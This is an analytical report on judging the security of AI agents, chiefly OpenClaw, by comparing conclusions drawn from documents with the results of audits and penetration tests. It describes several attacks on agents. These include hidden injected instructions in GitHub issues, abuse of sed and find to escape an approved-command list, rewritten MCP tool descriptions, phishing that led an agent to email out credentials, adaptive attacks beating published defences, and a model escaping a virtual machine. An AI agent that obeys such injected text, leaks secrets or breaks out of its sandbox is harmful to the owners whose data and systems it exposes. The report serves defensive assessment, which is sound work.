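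Another difference, more important to a team, is that the list of findings the developers normally close without action grew from eight items in May to ten in September. One new item covers automatic approval of new devices over SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine. The other covers the default that lets agents read and message each other's conversations across the whole Gateway. Two colleagues with separate agents on one Gateway who relied on the May list would not have learned from it that this default existed or that the developers would normally close reports about it.

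We can't tell from the two pages alone whether the developers changed the default over the summer or already had it in May and only documented it later. The release notes or the code from the months in between could settle that.

Sometimes the documentation itself records a change. The May page describes a security check that owners can run on their installation. Part of the check looks for settings that suggest the owner still expects commands to run in the sandbox, although the setting that decides this "now defaults to auto". Searching a security page for "now" is useful because the word often marks a default that older articles describe differently.

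A secondary source is only as current as the evidence it cites. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers information up to 31 December 2025, and the study of 470 OpenClaw advisories mixes counts from February and April. An analyst who quotes either in December 2026 should give the date of the underlying evidence, because the publication date can be months later.

### Changes without a new version number

The version number identifies OpenClaw's own code. Much of an agent's behavior depends on things outside that code, which other people can change without the version number changing.

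The model is the most important part that can change while the version number stays the same. In version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw added support for `openai/chat-latest`, a name that always points to OpenAI's current version of one ChatGPT model. The default is a fixed model, but if an owner chooses this name instead, OpenAI can switch the model behind it overnight. The new model may resist prompt injection better or worse, so attack-success rates for the old model no longer apply, even though the installation still reports 2026.5.7.

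Skills can change even faster. According to the May documentation, OpenClaw can detect an edited skill file and use the new text on the agent's next turn. Connecting a Mac to the Gateway can also make more skills available during a conversation. The developers advise owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. A review of the skills provides no evidence about changes made to the files afterward.

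Plugins have their own version numbers, and OpenClaw updates them from npm after it updates the main program. On the extended-stable line, it normally matches official plugins to the main program's exact version, so one number identifies both. On the other lines, or where the owner has locked a plugin to a certain version, the analyst needs a separate list of plugins and their versions.

Changes to tool descriptions are easier to miss than new versions. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol gets a list of tools from each connected server, with names and descriptions that the model reads. Whoever runs a remote server can rewrite these descriptions at any time, without the agent's owner installing anything. A harmless description could later be changed to include an instruction to send files elsewhere. This attack would not appear in the agent's release history or in an earlier review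 of the server.

With a hosted agent, nearly everything can change in this way. The developer can alter the hidden instructions, permission rules, attack filters or model on its own servers, for all customers or only some, and the documentation may stay the same. The date of the evidence therefore has to serve as the version number, though it is imperfect if two customers receive different settings on the same day. A buyer can reasonably ask the vendor which of these changes it announces and how far in advance.

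### Attackers within hours

Attackers can react to a new advisory in much less than the four months that a statement about security might last. The best-documented case among AI agents concerns PraisonAI, an open-source program for running several agents together. In *CVE-2026-44338*, Clark (2026) describes what the security company Sysdig saw on systems it runs to measure how quickly attackers respond.

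PraisonAI included an old server program with authentication switched off in the code. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start the owner's configured workflow without a password. GitHub published the advisory on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later, a scanner that identified itself as `CVE-Detector/1.0` requested the list of agents without a login token.

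The scanner made two passes, eight minutes apart, with about 70 requests each. The first looked for common mistakes on any web server. The second concentrated on AI agents and included an address specific to PraisonAI, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The scanner never tried to start a workflow, and Clark interprets the visit as a check for vulnerable machines that someone could attack later. "Exploited in under four hours" would therefore exaggerate what Sysdig saw, although reading the list of agents does rely on the missing login check.

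The four hours are counted from the GitHub advisory, but the CVE was probably public earlier. The copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2026) contains a CISA assessment from 8 May, three days before the advisory, and CISA adds these assessments to records that are already published. CISA also noted that a working demonstration of the attack already existed. Counted from that assessment, the scanner took a little over three days. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks on running systems, and the shorter figure suits its argument that owners need such software.

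Either figure is short compared with the usual time between software reviews. A company that reassesses its agents every month would probably have missed the whole episode. PraisonAI had about 7,100 stars on GitHub, a small fraction of OpenClaw's, so an obscure project cannot count on attackers to overlook it.

Updating quickly might not have helped at first. The advisory names version 4.6.34 as fixed, but Clark reports that the newest version on PyPI, the main distribution site for Python programs, was still 4.6.33 at the time of publication. If that was so when the advisory appeared, attackers learned of the flaw before most users could install the fix. An owner could still have shut the server down or blocked access to it from the internet.

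The same gap is a drawback of OpenClaw's extended-stable line. An assessment stays valid for longer, but an owner who has to install each fix by hand may be slow when a fix is urgent. A company that chooses this line needs someone to watch both the project's own advisories and the CVE list. The GitHub advisory for the token flaw came three days before the CVE, while for PraisonAI the CVE seems to have come first.

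Old evidence could have protected PraisonAI's users better than a fast alert. The affected versions start at 2.5.6. The code contained the line `AUTH_ENABLED = False`, and the sample configuration made the server reachable from other machines. An analyst who read those two files before May could have advised owners to keep the server off the public internet. Owners who followed that advice would have been out of the scanner's reach before anyone published the advisory.

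## How do conclusions from documents compare with the results of testing?

An analyst could have found PraisonAI's missing login check by reading two files, but other weaknesses appear only when someone attacks the running software. Comparing conclusions from published material with testers' findings helps to distinguish the two kinds. This comparison is possible for OpenClaw because Suwansathit and colleagues worked out common causes of its flaws from advisories published up to mid-April 2026, and professional auditors examined the software later that year.

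### The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw

Trail of Bits carried out the audit under Patch the Planet, its joint project with OpenAI. OpenClaw calls the audit "broad" on its blog. ClawBeat has a summary of the results, which a language model wrote from OpenClaw's own post of 21 September. The summary doesn't give the version or the parts of the code that the auditors examined.

The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: 2 of high severity, 16 of medium and 6 of low. The developers handled them in 27 private advisories, so a count of advisories would have slightly overstated the number of flaws. According to ClawBeat, versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 contain fixes for all "actionable" issues, so the developers may have chosen not to fix a few. ClawBeat also labels 2026.7.33 as long-term support, but the version number fits OpenClaw's extended-stable line.

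Only 8% of the audit's findings were rated high severity and none were critical, whereas in the study of 470 advisories, 45% of those about the Gateway were critical or high. Earlier researchers may already have found most of the worst flaws, but the way the auditors rated findings could also explain part of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers check each finding against the project's own threat model and reassess its severity before they report it. If they did this for OpenClaw, they would probably have dropped attacks that rely on prompt injection alone, because the developers exclude them. Readers could then conclude little from the absence of critical findings about prompt injection, the attack that most owners should worry about.

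The audit also relied partly on reading code. ClawBeat describes AI-assisted research with Codex, followed by human review. Across the programme, engineers reproduce the evidence for each flaw, usually by running the software, but they and their models also search source code. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* offers selected projects one engineer for a full week. If OpenClaw had the standard arrangement, a week was short for a program with 15 chat adapters and its own sandbox, even with a model doing much of the searching.

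### Do the audit's causes match the advisories?

ClawBeat lists four recurring problems from the audit. Three of them resemble causes that an analyst could have inferred from the advisories.

| Problem in the audit | Nearest cause in the earlier advisories | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions get lost when a request passes through several steps | Each component makes its own decision about whom to trust | Close |
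| The program has several internal names for the same thing | Adapters recognise people by names that can change | Partial |
| The program checks one thing and then acts on another | The command policy judges text that the shell interprets differently | Close |
| A running task keeps access that the owner has withdrawn | None | New |

In *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, a discussion started by kykeonaut, Steinberger explained a flaw from earlier in the year in which permissions were lost. The developers had fixed one route for approving new devices so that it passed the requester's permissions to the function that made the decision. A chat command called the same function without passing them, and the function allowed the request when they were missing. Someone who could already send commands through the Gateway could therefore approve a device with administrator rights. Readers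 of his explanation had good reason to look for other routes with the same gap.

The conclusions from documents and the test results match less closely on names than they seem to, because they involve different problems. A stranger who picks the display name "alice" exploits a name that outsiders control, but two internal names for one tool or account can cause trouble even if no outsider can change either of them.

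The problem of withdrawn access seems to be new, and a study of advisories could reasonably miss it because it depends on timing. An analyst who reads a permission check can see that it refuses people without permission, but can less easily notice that the program runs the check only once, at the start of a task that may last for hours.

Some public records now describe specific flaws of this sort. stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw* lists a CVE from 26 September in ClawHub, the site for sharing skills. People who had published a skill for an organisation could still transfer or delete it after losing their rights there. Another CVE from the same day describes a sandbox flaw. An attacker could swap the target of a file operation after the safety check, making OpenClaw delete or rename something outside the permitted folder. These are examples of the same problems, but they may not be the flaws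 the audit found. The page doesn't name the people who reported them, and OpenClaw fixed the sandbox flaw in version 2026.7.1, before the two releases that ClawBeat names.

#### How much the agreement is worth

The auditors could read the same advisories. One of the programme's tools takes old CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and searches other code for variants. Neither OpenAI nor Trail of Bits says that engineers used this tool on OpenClaw, but they would have had little reason to ignore several hundred public records about OpenClaw. People who search for a known mistake will find more of it, so the audit isn't evidence that this mistake was the most common one left in the code.

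The causes are also rather general. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance to the theory that scattered permission checks explain most of OpenClaw's flaws. If the theory is right, an audit will find permission errors 95% of the time. But such errors are common in any program with many users and tools, so an audit might find them 80% of the time even if the theory is wrong. With these made-up but plausible figures, the chance that the theory is right rises only to

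0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The audit better supports the more modest claim that an analyst who read the advisories in April could have predicted that OpenClaw contained more mistakes of the same types. The auditors found such mistakes, and the prediction holds even if they used the advisories to decide where to look. But the analyst could not have predicted from the advisories that there would be 24 findings, that two would be serious, or which functions would contain them.

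### IBM's tests of two closed products

Analysts of closed products usually have no code and few advisories to learn from. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team at IBM Research found when it attacked two such products in 2025.

One of the systems tested was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs in GitHub projects. A developer starts it by tagging an issue. Several model-driven agents then look for the faulty code and suggest a fix, and others can write the change. The testers had the source code, an infrastructure diagram and a separate copy of the service to attack, though they say the inside information only saved them time.

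An attacker only needed to be able to open a GitHub issue. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text. GitHub shows such a link as blank space, but the assistant reads the raw text, so a developer could tag an apparently harmless issue and start the attack. When the issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct and changed its own copy of the code to match.

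The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. Two ordinary tools on that list, `sed` and `find`, have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had blocked one such option of `find` but missed another that does nearly the same thing. The testers used these gaps to take control of the assistant's container, from which they could reach stored copies of the projects that used the service. The company's monitoring did not flag this because the activity came from one of its own trusted services.

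The other product, a platform for building chatbots and giving them tools, let customers run any Python code. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The testers could also bypass the model by using a debugging screen. Inside the container they found certificates, addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

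#### Could an outsider have predicted the findings?

The paper doesn't name either product, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the vendors' documentation or with vulnerability records. But they can work out roughly what they would have learned from ordinary documentation.

A description of the GitHub assistant's features would have shown that text from strangers reaches a model that can run commands. The platform's instructions would have shown that customers could supply their own Python code. Either fact is enough to make an analyst ask what contains the code if it is hostile.

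Documentation might well have given a misleading answer. Both products ran code in containers, so their vendors could truthfully have said so on a security page. The AI Agent Index might then have recorded this as isolation. The page would not have mentioned leftover files or a forgotten certificate, because the people who write such pages usually don't know about them.

The developers' replies show what they had relied on. The team behind the GitHub assistant argued that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", which resembles Anthropic's position on trusted folders. A published trust model would have let buyers see the team's position before they installed the product. But an outsider could not have known that the developers also assumed the existing cloud infrastructure was safe enough because it had hosted other applications.

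The test results show that internal reviews and closed code don't reliably prevent the mistakes that researchers find in open agents. They can't show how common these weaknesses are, because they cover only two products that one team happened to test. The overlooked option in `find` is almost the same error as the abbreviation that got past OpenClaw's command policy. An analyst assessing a closed agent that uses an approved-command list can therefore learn from OpenClaw's advisories.

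Eykholt and colleagues also read OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026, and their account shows how desk work goes wrong. They write that tools run in hardened Docker sandboxes, but later that the main session has no sandbox by default. OpenClaw's documentation supports the later statement. Their table of defences lists six parts of the program as formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet their specification. They add in a note below the table that the repository with the proofs had been removed and that the details are unknown, so an analyst who copied only the table would report six proofs that nobody can inspect.

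### Twelve defences and attacks made to fit them

Some vendors answer worries about prompt injection by pointing to a published defence with good test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them.

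The near-zero figures also came from tests, so this result does not simply show that testing is better than reading documents. The earlier testers had mostly used fixed collections of attacks, or weak search methods that took no account of the defence. An analyst who read how they had chosen their attacks could have distrusted the figures without running anything.

The high rates also need careful interpretation. The researchers had time, computing power and often knowledge of how the defence worked, so their results show what a determined attacker can achieve. A randomly chosen hostile web page would succeed much less often. The researchers also tested the defences mostly in isolation, whereas a real agent may have a sandbox or an approval step that limits the damage when a defence fails.

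Attackers can adapt in practice. IBM's testers noticed that the GitHub assistant posted detailed comments even after a failed injection. An attacker could have practised on their own project, used the comments to improve the attack, and tried it on a valuable target only once it worked.

Tests of this quality remain scarce in the research on agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released code, prompts or data. Few of the evaluations used attacks that adapted to the defence. Most of the studies covered single agents, and threats that build up over a long time or spread between agents received less attention. The review may have missed better work whose material was not released. An analyst who finds a low attack-success rate should assume that the attacks did not adapt to the defence unless the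 testers say otherwise.

### What reading can settle and what needs a test

The comparisons suggest a rough division. The table gives the evidence that would normally settle each kind of question for a stated version.

| Property | What usually settles it | Is reading enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Documentation for that version, or its code | Yes |
| A missing control | The code, or an admission by the developer | Usually |
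| Attacks the developer won't treat as flaws | The trust model | Yes |
| Settings of one installation | Its configuration files | Yes, with access to them |
| Resistance to manipulation | Repeated, adapted attacks on the same model and tools | No |
| Strength of a sandbox | Attempts to escape from it | Only to find weaknesses |
| Interactions between components | Attacks on the whole running agent | Sometimes |

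Default settings are the clearest case of something that can be confirmed without attacking the software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw 2.0's new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. It also reports that the program's new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk, which can also be confirmed without an attack.

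An analyst may learn nothing new from testing a default. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an experiment with OpenClaw 2026.9.3 and a small language model on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its working folder, but OpenClaw's security check had already warned the tester that sandboxing was off, which is the documented default. The agent refused one request to create a file outside the folder. That refusal came from the model, so it is not evidence of a barrier in the software. With another model or a differently worded request, the agent might have created the file.

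#### Manipulation

Documents can show what an agent could do if its model followed instructions in hostile text, but not how often the model will follow them. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a test by Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis, who gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox containing invented passwords and customer records. Yashar ran four phishing simulations on models from Google and OpenAI. The agent failed both simulations that relied on social engineering, and in one it sent cloud keys and database passwords to an outside address after someone asked for access to a test system.

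An analyst could have predicted from OpenClaw's documentation that an agent with email access could send those passwords, but only testing showed that an ordinary request was enough to make it do so. Both models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, now have successors, and an owner who uses a successor would need a new test.

Approval steps have a similar problem. Reading can confirm that a program asks the user before it runs a command, but not that it asks before every dangerous command. Trail of Bits' *machine learning* mentions that its researchers bypassed the human approval step in three agent platforms and ran their own code.

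#### Sandboxes

An analyst can often find a sandbox's weaknesses by reading. For example, if its settings give the agent access to the owner's home folder, the analyst doesn't need a test to find the problem. But even if the settings look right, the analyst still doesn't know whether the software that enforces them has flaws.

Virtual machines have a good reputation as sandboxes because they separate the agent from the host more thoroughly than containers do. Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine that people use to contain agents, and it escaped three times. In the last escape, the model found and combined three previously unknown flaws, which a reader could not have learned about from vulnerability records. The test also changes what an analyst should assume about attackers, because a sandbox that was adequate against a careless model may not contain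 one that is good at breaking out.

#### Interactions

Reading can reveal flaws in how components interact, but the number of possible combinations makes them hard to find. A patient reader who traced every call to one function could have found the device-approval flaw that Steinberger described. But Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into ten components, which can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the components in each combination may interact in several ways.

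The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* describes four flaws that the security firm Cyera called Claw Chain. Together, they let an attacker go from reading data to lasting control. According to Cyera, each step looks like normal agent behaviour to conventional security tools. An analyst reading four separate advisories would have had to notice that each attack produced what the next one needed. People do make such connections by reading, but the only good way to confirm that the steps work together is to test them on a running agent.

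### What tests leave out

Defenders of document review can reply that test results are also narrow, because a test covers only one version, one configuration and the attacks the testers thought of and had time to try.

OpenClaw has three sandbox modes, four ways to handle permission for commands and at least 15 chat services, which makes at least 180 combinations. Testing each one on all nine releases from September would take at least 1,620 runs, even with a single model and a single attack. Many combinations behave alike, so nobody needs to test them all, but the tester has to read the code or documentation to find out which ones behave alike.

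The Trail of Bits audit shows how soon audited software can change. Version 2026.8.1, which included fixes for the flaws the audit found, was also the release known as OpenClaw 2.0. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw rolls out system-wide overhaul, updates security controls across agent platform* (2026) reports changes to installation, messaging, memory, plugins and the browser app, and describes them as a rebuild of the whole system. The developers also added fixes to the older 2026.7 line, so the auditors presumably found at least some of the flaws in code from before the rebuild. An owner who installed 2.0 because it had passed an audit got the fixes, but also a lot of code that the auditors may never have seen.

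The number of recorded changes to OpenClaw more than doubled between the spring and GitHub's count in late August, so any test from the spring predates most of them. Code reviews go out of date too, and CertiK's *OpenClaw security report* warns that it uses only information from before 18 March. But someone who has read the old code can compare it with the new version and recheck only what changed, while a tester usually has to repeat the attack.

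Even good auditors miss vulnerabilities. One maintainer in the Patch the Planet programme told Trail of Bits that the engineers took four days to find nine new vulnerabilities in a project that had been audited the year before. Another said that several audits and a long search with language models had missed some of the bugs. The maintainers meant these comments as praise, but they are also a reason to trust all audits less, including those by Trail of Bits. OpenClaw may still have undiscovered flaws after this audit.

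A successful attack also proves more than a failed one. Yashar needed only one leaked password to refute the claim that the agent would keep passwords safe. If all four simulated attacks had failed, an owner would have learned only how the agent handled those four phishing emails. Reading an agent's code can sometimes support a stronger claim that an attack can't work. If the code contains no tool for sending email and no way to run commands or open network connections, the agent can't email a password to anyone, whatever the attacker writes. Few useful agents are that limited, but many have some capabilities that their owners could remove.

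Finally, outsiders can't repeat many tests. IBM's team attacked unnamed products in a private environment. A hosted service may change before anyone else can try the same attack, and researchers often withhold details until the developer has released a fix. Baek and colleagues note that even public code and data don't guarantee that others can repeat an experiment. By contrast, an analyst with a saved copy of the document or source code can check every step of another analyst's reasoning, even years later. The result of an unrepeatable test can still be right, but readers have to judge it as testimony, by asking who the testers were, what they had to gain and how precisely they described what they did.

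## How can an analyst reach and write a verdict that others can check?

Readers can check a verdict if the analyst shows how each piece of evidence led to it. The following procedure produces that record.

1. Restate the claim with its five parts: property, attacker, configuration, version and date.
2. Write down what would refute the claim.
3. Look for evidence for and against it, and note the searches that found nothing.
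4. Trace each item to the person or organisation that first reported it.
5. Record the version and date that each item describes.
6. Grade each item by how thoroughly someone has checked it and what its author stood to gain.
7. Conclude that the claim is supported, contradicted, undetermined, or true only under stated conditions.
8. Name the events that would reopen the verdict, and give it an expiry date.

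People often skip the second step and start by collecting evidence. They can then easily accept a page titled "Sandboxing" as confirmation that an agent runs in a sandbox. Writing "false if the sandbox is off by default" first leads them to check the default setting.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The procedure borrows from assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. British regulators have required one type, the safety case, from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s. Engineers also write them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

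An assurance case has a claim, evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Security pages usually leave out the argument. That OpenClaw has a Docker sandbox is evidence, and that a hostile web page cannot read the owner's files is a claim. To get from one to the other, an engineer would divide the claim into smaller ones:

- OpenClaw sends every shell command to the sandbox.
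- The sandbox has no access to the owner's other files.
- A hostile command cannot break out of the sandbox.

The main claim is true only if all three supporting claims are, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure of each of the first two and 60% sure of the third, that nothing can break out. If the three are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 54%. Perfect documentation of the first two would raise this only to 60%.

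Engineers also look for defeaters, which are facts that break the argument even though the evidence is genuine. A setting that lets some commands run outside the sandbox would be a defeater here.

### "Commands run by OpenClaw are confined to a sandbox"

With all five parts included, this claim becomes: "As of 5 December 2026, in the releases current in late November, the author of a web page the agent reads cannot use the agent's shell commands to read or change the owner's files outside the sandbox." An owner should replace "the releases current in late November" with the installed version number.

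The analyst needs to give the claim a separate verdict for each of two configurations. The default configuration is a fresh installation with unchanged settings. In the hardened configuration, the sandbox mode is `all`, the agent uses the standard Docker container, the owner has shared no host folders with it, and "elevated" mode is off.

OpenClaw's defaults are easy to assess because the November documentation and *The trust boundary*, a September page that mostly promotes the design, both give them as no sandbox and no approval prompts.

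The hardened configuration takes more work. According to the September page, the standard container has no network access, a read-only root file system and a user without administrator rights, and OpenClaw rejects attempts to send individual commands to the host while a sandbox is active. But an analyst who read only that page would have missed a defeater described in OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, as it stood on 24 November. Elevated mode runs a command outside an ordinary sandbox, and either a chat command or the tool call itself can request it. The September statement about rejected commands probably concerns a separate setting that chooses where a command runs, in which case both pages are right.

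Owners can restrict elevated mode to certain senders, but this may not stop a hostile web page, because the page's text arrives in a permitted sender's conversation. Turning the mode off is safer. The November page also describes a stricter option that the May sandboxing page did not mention, in which an administrator gives a user a role that requires a sandbox. Elevated mode cannot override that requirement, and OpenClaw refuses to run a command if it cannot create the sandbox.

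Several advisories concern the container boundary. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (February 2026) describes how injected settings could give the container access to host folders or the host's network. By May, the developers had documented checks that block host networking and dangerous folders.

OSV's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (March 2026) describes a way for a sandbox to join another container's network. OSV lists a score of 9.0 under one version of CVSS and 6.9 under another, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw* gives the flaw 9.3 under that second version. According to VulnCheck, the attacker is a trusted operator who changes a network setting. The flaw therefore has little bearing on a claim about attacks by the author of a web page, and an analyst who ranked the evidence by score would have given it far too much weight.

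The flaw that let sandboxed agents send commands to a paired device is more relevant, because a manipulated model could have made the request. The four Claw Chain flaws are also more relevant. The Next Web reports that they were in OpenClaw's own sandbox code, so until OpenClaw's developers fixed them, they would also have affected installations protected by NemoClaw, an Nvidia security layer.

| Evidence | Source and date | Effect on the claim | Weight for late-November releases |
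|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox off, no approval prompts | OpenClaw, September | Contradicts it for the default | Strong, because the developers admit it |
| Mode `all` covers every session | OpenClaw, November | Supports it for the hardened configuration | Moderate, because it describes the design |
| Elevated mode leaves the sandbox | OpenClaw, November | Contradicts it if the mode is on | Strong |
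| Injected settings could open the container | OSV, February | Contradicts it for old versions | Weak |
| Commands could go to a paired device | OSV, May | Contradicts it from 2026.4.5 until the fix in 2026.4.10 | Weak |
| Claw Chain | The Next Web | Contradicts it for versions before the fix | Weak |
| Audit with 24 confirmed flaws | ClawBeat, September | Unclear, because the summary does not mention the sandbox | Weak |

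For the default configuration, the claim is contradicted. An attacker who manipulates the model does not need to escape from anything.

The verdict on the hardened configuration is undetermined. The documentation supports the first two of the smaller claims, but little evidence supports the third. The known flaws have fixes, but researchers found dozens in the sandbox component within a few months, so it would be rash to assume that none remain. The Trail of Bits audit would help if its report showed that the auditors had tried to escape this configuration. Without that, the best new evidence would be a published attempt by capable testers to escape the installed version.

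An owner who has to choose today can still use this result. The hardened configuration is clearly better against this attacker, because a hostile command must escape the container before it can reach the owner's files.

### Wording the four outcomes

Each verdict in this table comes from the sandbox example.

| Outcome | Wording that the evidence supports | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "A default installation runs commands on the host without approval, according to the developers' documentation from September and November 2026." | "Anyone can run commands on an OpenClaw user's computer." |
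| Contradicted | "In a default installation, commands are not confined to a sandbox." | "OpenClaw has no sandbox." |
| Undetermined | "As of 5 December 2026, public evidence does not settle whether a hostile command could escape the hardened configuration. An escape test of the installed version would help." | "Nobody has shown an escape from the current version, so the sandbox is secure." |
| True only under stated conditions | "OpenClaw sends every shell command to the sandbox if the mode is `all` and elevated mode is off." | "OpenClaw runs commands in a sandbox." |

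The claim "anyone can run commands" leaves out the sender check, which blocks most strangers. "OpenClaw has no sandbox" describes one configuration as if it were the whole product, and an owner who believed it might never switch the sandbox on.

An analyst who reaches an undetermined verdict should name the missing evidence. Otherwise a vendor can present the verdict as a pass and a competitor can present it as a failure.

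A conditional verdict is useful only if the owner can check the conditions. OpenClaw owners can do this with `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints the settings that apply to a conversation. Running the command goes beyond desk assessment, but the owner can run it and send the analyst the output, with the date and version.

### LibVulnWatch

A language model can now carry out much of this procedure. *LibVulnWatch* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assesses open-source AI libraries from public material. The system covers licensing, security, maintenance, regulation and dependencies (the other packages a library needs).

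For each subject, a model-driven agent writes search queries, collects evidence from documentation, code repositories and vulnerability databases, and drafts findings with citations. If a quality check finds too little evidence, the agent searches again, up to a set limit. Another agent combines the drafts into a report for a public leaderboard. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and spent about ten cents per library.

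Each subject gets a score from 1 for high risk to 5 for low risk. The model is instructed to focus on the worst problem it finds and to treat missing information as high risk. That suits a cautious buyer, but it gives the same score to a library with no security policy and one whose policy the search missed. Several recent CVEs also count as high risk, so a library can score badly because many people have examined it.

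The researchers assessed 20 libraries, including PyTorch, LangChain and nine frameworks for building agents. All 20 scored 1, the lowest possible score, for dependencies. For security, 17 scored 1 and the other three scored 3. Because these scores vary so little, the overall ranking depends mostly on the remaining subjects. Nvidia's TensorRT came first with 15 points out of 25, and LangGraph, an agent framework, tied for last with 9. Both scored 1 for security and dependencies, and TensorRT's six-point lead came entirely from licensing and maintenance. A buyer who chose TensorRT as the most secure library because it ranked first would have misread the ranking.

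The paper's formula also defines the overall score as an average, but its results table lists totals. TensorRT's score of 15 would be 3.0 under the formula.

To validate the system, Wu and colleagues compared its reports with OpenSSF Scorecard, a program that checks a project's security practices. A language model often made the comparison. For most libraries, the reports covered 55% to 88% of the Scorecard checks that applied. They also contained 4 to 19 findings per library that Scorecard did not have, with the most for LangChain.

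This shows that the reports covered many of the same topics as Scorecard, but not that their conclusions were correct. An additional finding could be a discovery or a mistake. An analyst could reasonably use LibVulnWatch to find sources, but should open each source before relying on a score.

### What scores and badges measure

OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically checks a code repository for practices such as code review, a published security policy and automatic dependency updates. It scores each practice out of ten. These scores measure how a project is run, so a project could do well on all of them and still release an agent that runs commands without asking, because its developers chose that default.

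Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, tested whether Scorecard results predict how many reported vulnerabilities npm and Python packages have. Their models explained only about 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities, probably because well-run projects attract more researchers and publish more of what they find. Scorecard may still identify careless projects, but this study gives no reason to expect few vulnerabilities in a package with a high score.

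The same foundation awards a best-practices badge, for which projects certify themselves. OpenSSF's *agentic-security-harness* shows the answers from one project that passed, a toolkit for testing agents. The badge requires projects to acknowledge most bug reports from recent months. The project answered that no qualifying reports were waiting for acknowledgement, which would also be true of a project with no users.

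An analyst can still infer from the badge that certain evidence should exist. To pass, a project must publish a way to report vulnerabilities and keep a searchable archive of bug reports. Its release notes must normally identify fixes for vulnerabilities that were already public. OpenSSF warns on the same page that no set of practices can guarantee software without vulnerabilities.

Adversa AI's risk score is more relevant to an owner because it concerns what an attacker could do with the agent. As of 1 June, Adversa's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* rated the default configuration 8.58 out of 10 for attack surface (the ways hostile input can reach the agent) and 9.25 out of 10 for blast radius (what an attacker could then reach). It gave OpenClaw's defences 1 out of 15. The overall score was 4.24 out of 15, which Adversa labelled "High" in one place and put in the "critical band" in another.

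The numbers look more precise than they are. Four of the ten attack-surface ratings are "5 / 4", which is above the apparent maximum. All nine vulnerabilities Adversa lists had fixes by version 2026.4.23, so they are better evidence of past mistakes than of flaws in the software people could install in June. The overall score is also oddly close to the 4.01 Adversa gave HubSpot's Breeze, a hosted business product.

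Adversa AI's written findings are more useful than its scores because readers can check each one. The findings that the sandbox is off and that commands need no approval match OpenClaw's documentation. The finding that OpenClaw has no audit logging by default needs rechecking, because OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists several new records of messages and tool actions.

To test any such score convincingly, an analyst would rate many agents on one date and count the serious flaws found in them over the next year, adjusting for how hard people had searched. Neither LibVulnWatch's comparison with Scorecard nor Adversa's profile of OpenClaw does this.

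### Keeping the verdict checkable

An analyst should save each source on the day of reading, because developers edit their pages. The saved record should include the web address, the time and a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if the file is altered. For source code, the identifier of the exact commit can replace the hash. A copy in a public web archive is better than a private one, because readers don't have to trust the analyst's own copy.

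Before publishing, the analyst should send the developer the exact claim and the evidence table, ask which rows are wrong, and set a deadline. The analyst should not treat silence as agreement, since few developers sent the AI Agent Index substantive comments. If the developer disputes a row, the analyst should ask for a document or code change that others can inspect. The analyst can record an unsupported assurance in the table as the developer's statement, but it should not change the verdict by itself.

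An analyst who finds what looks like a new vulnerability in OpenClaw should email its developers before circulating a draft that describes the flaw. The developers ask people to report vulnerabilities this way and not to post them publicly before a fix.

### When the verdict expires

The events that reopen a verdict need to be specific. If "any security change" reopened a verdict, nearly every release would reopen it. OpenClaw's release notes describe one release with 1,245 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 232 contributors. In the sandbox example, a release that turns the sandbox on would reopen the verdict on the default configuration. A new advisory about the sandbox, a change to elevated mode or a published escape test would reopen the verdict on the hardened configuration.

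According to a warning in the same release notes, agents could now read other agents' conversations where owners had left certain settings unset. It was unclear from the May and September versions of the trust model whether the developers had changed this default or only documented an old one. The warning confirms that they had changed it. An analyst would therefore have to revisit a verdict about privacy between colleagues on one Gateway, but not the verdict about the sandbox.

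An upgrade can also leave old settings in place. OpenClaw version 2026.8.1 introduced permission modes for individual sessions, but according to its notes, existing sessions without a mode keep their previous settings. An owner who upgrades because of a favorable assessment of the new modes should also check the existing sessions.

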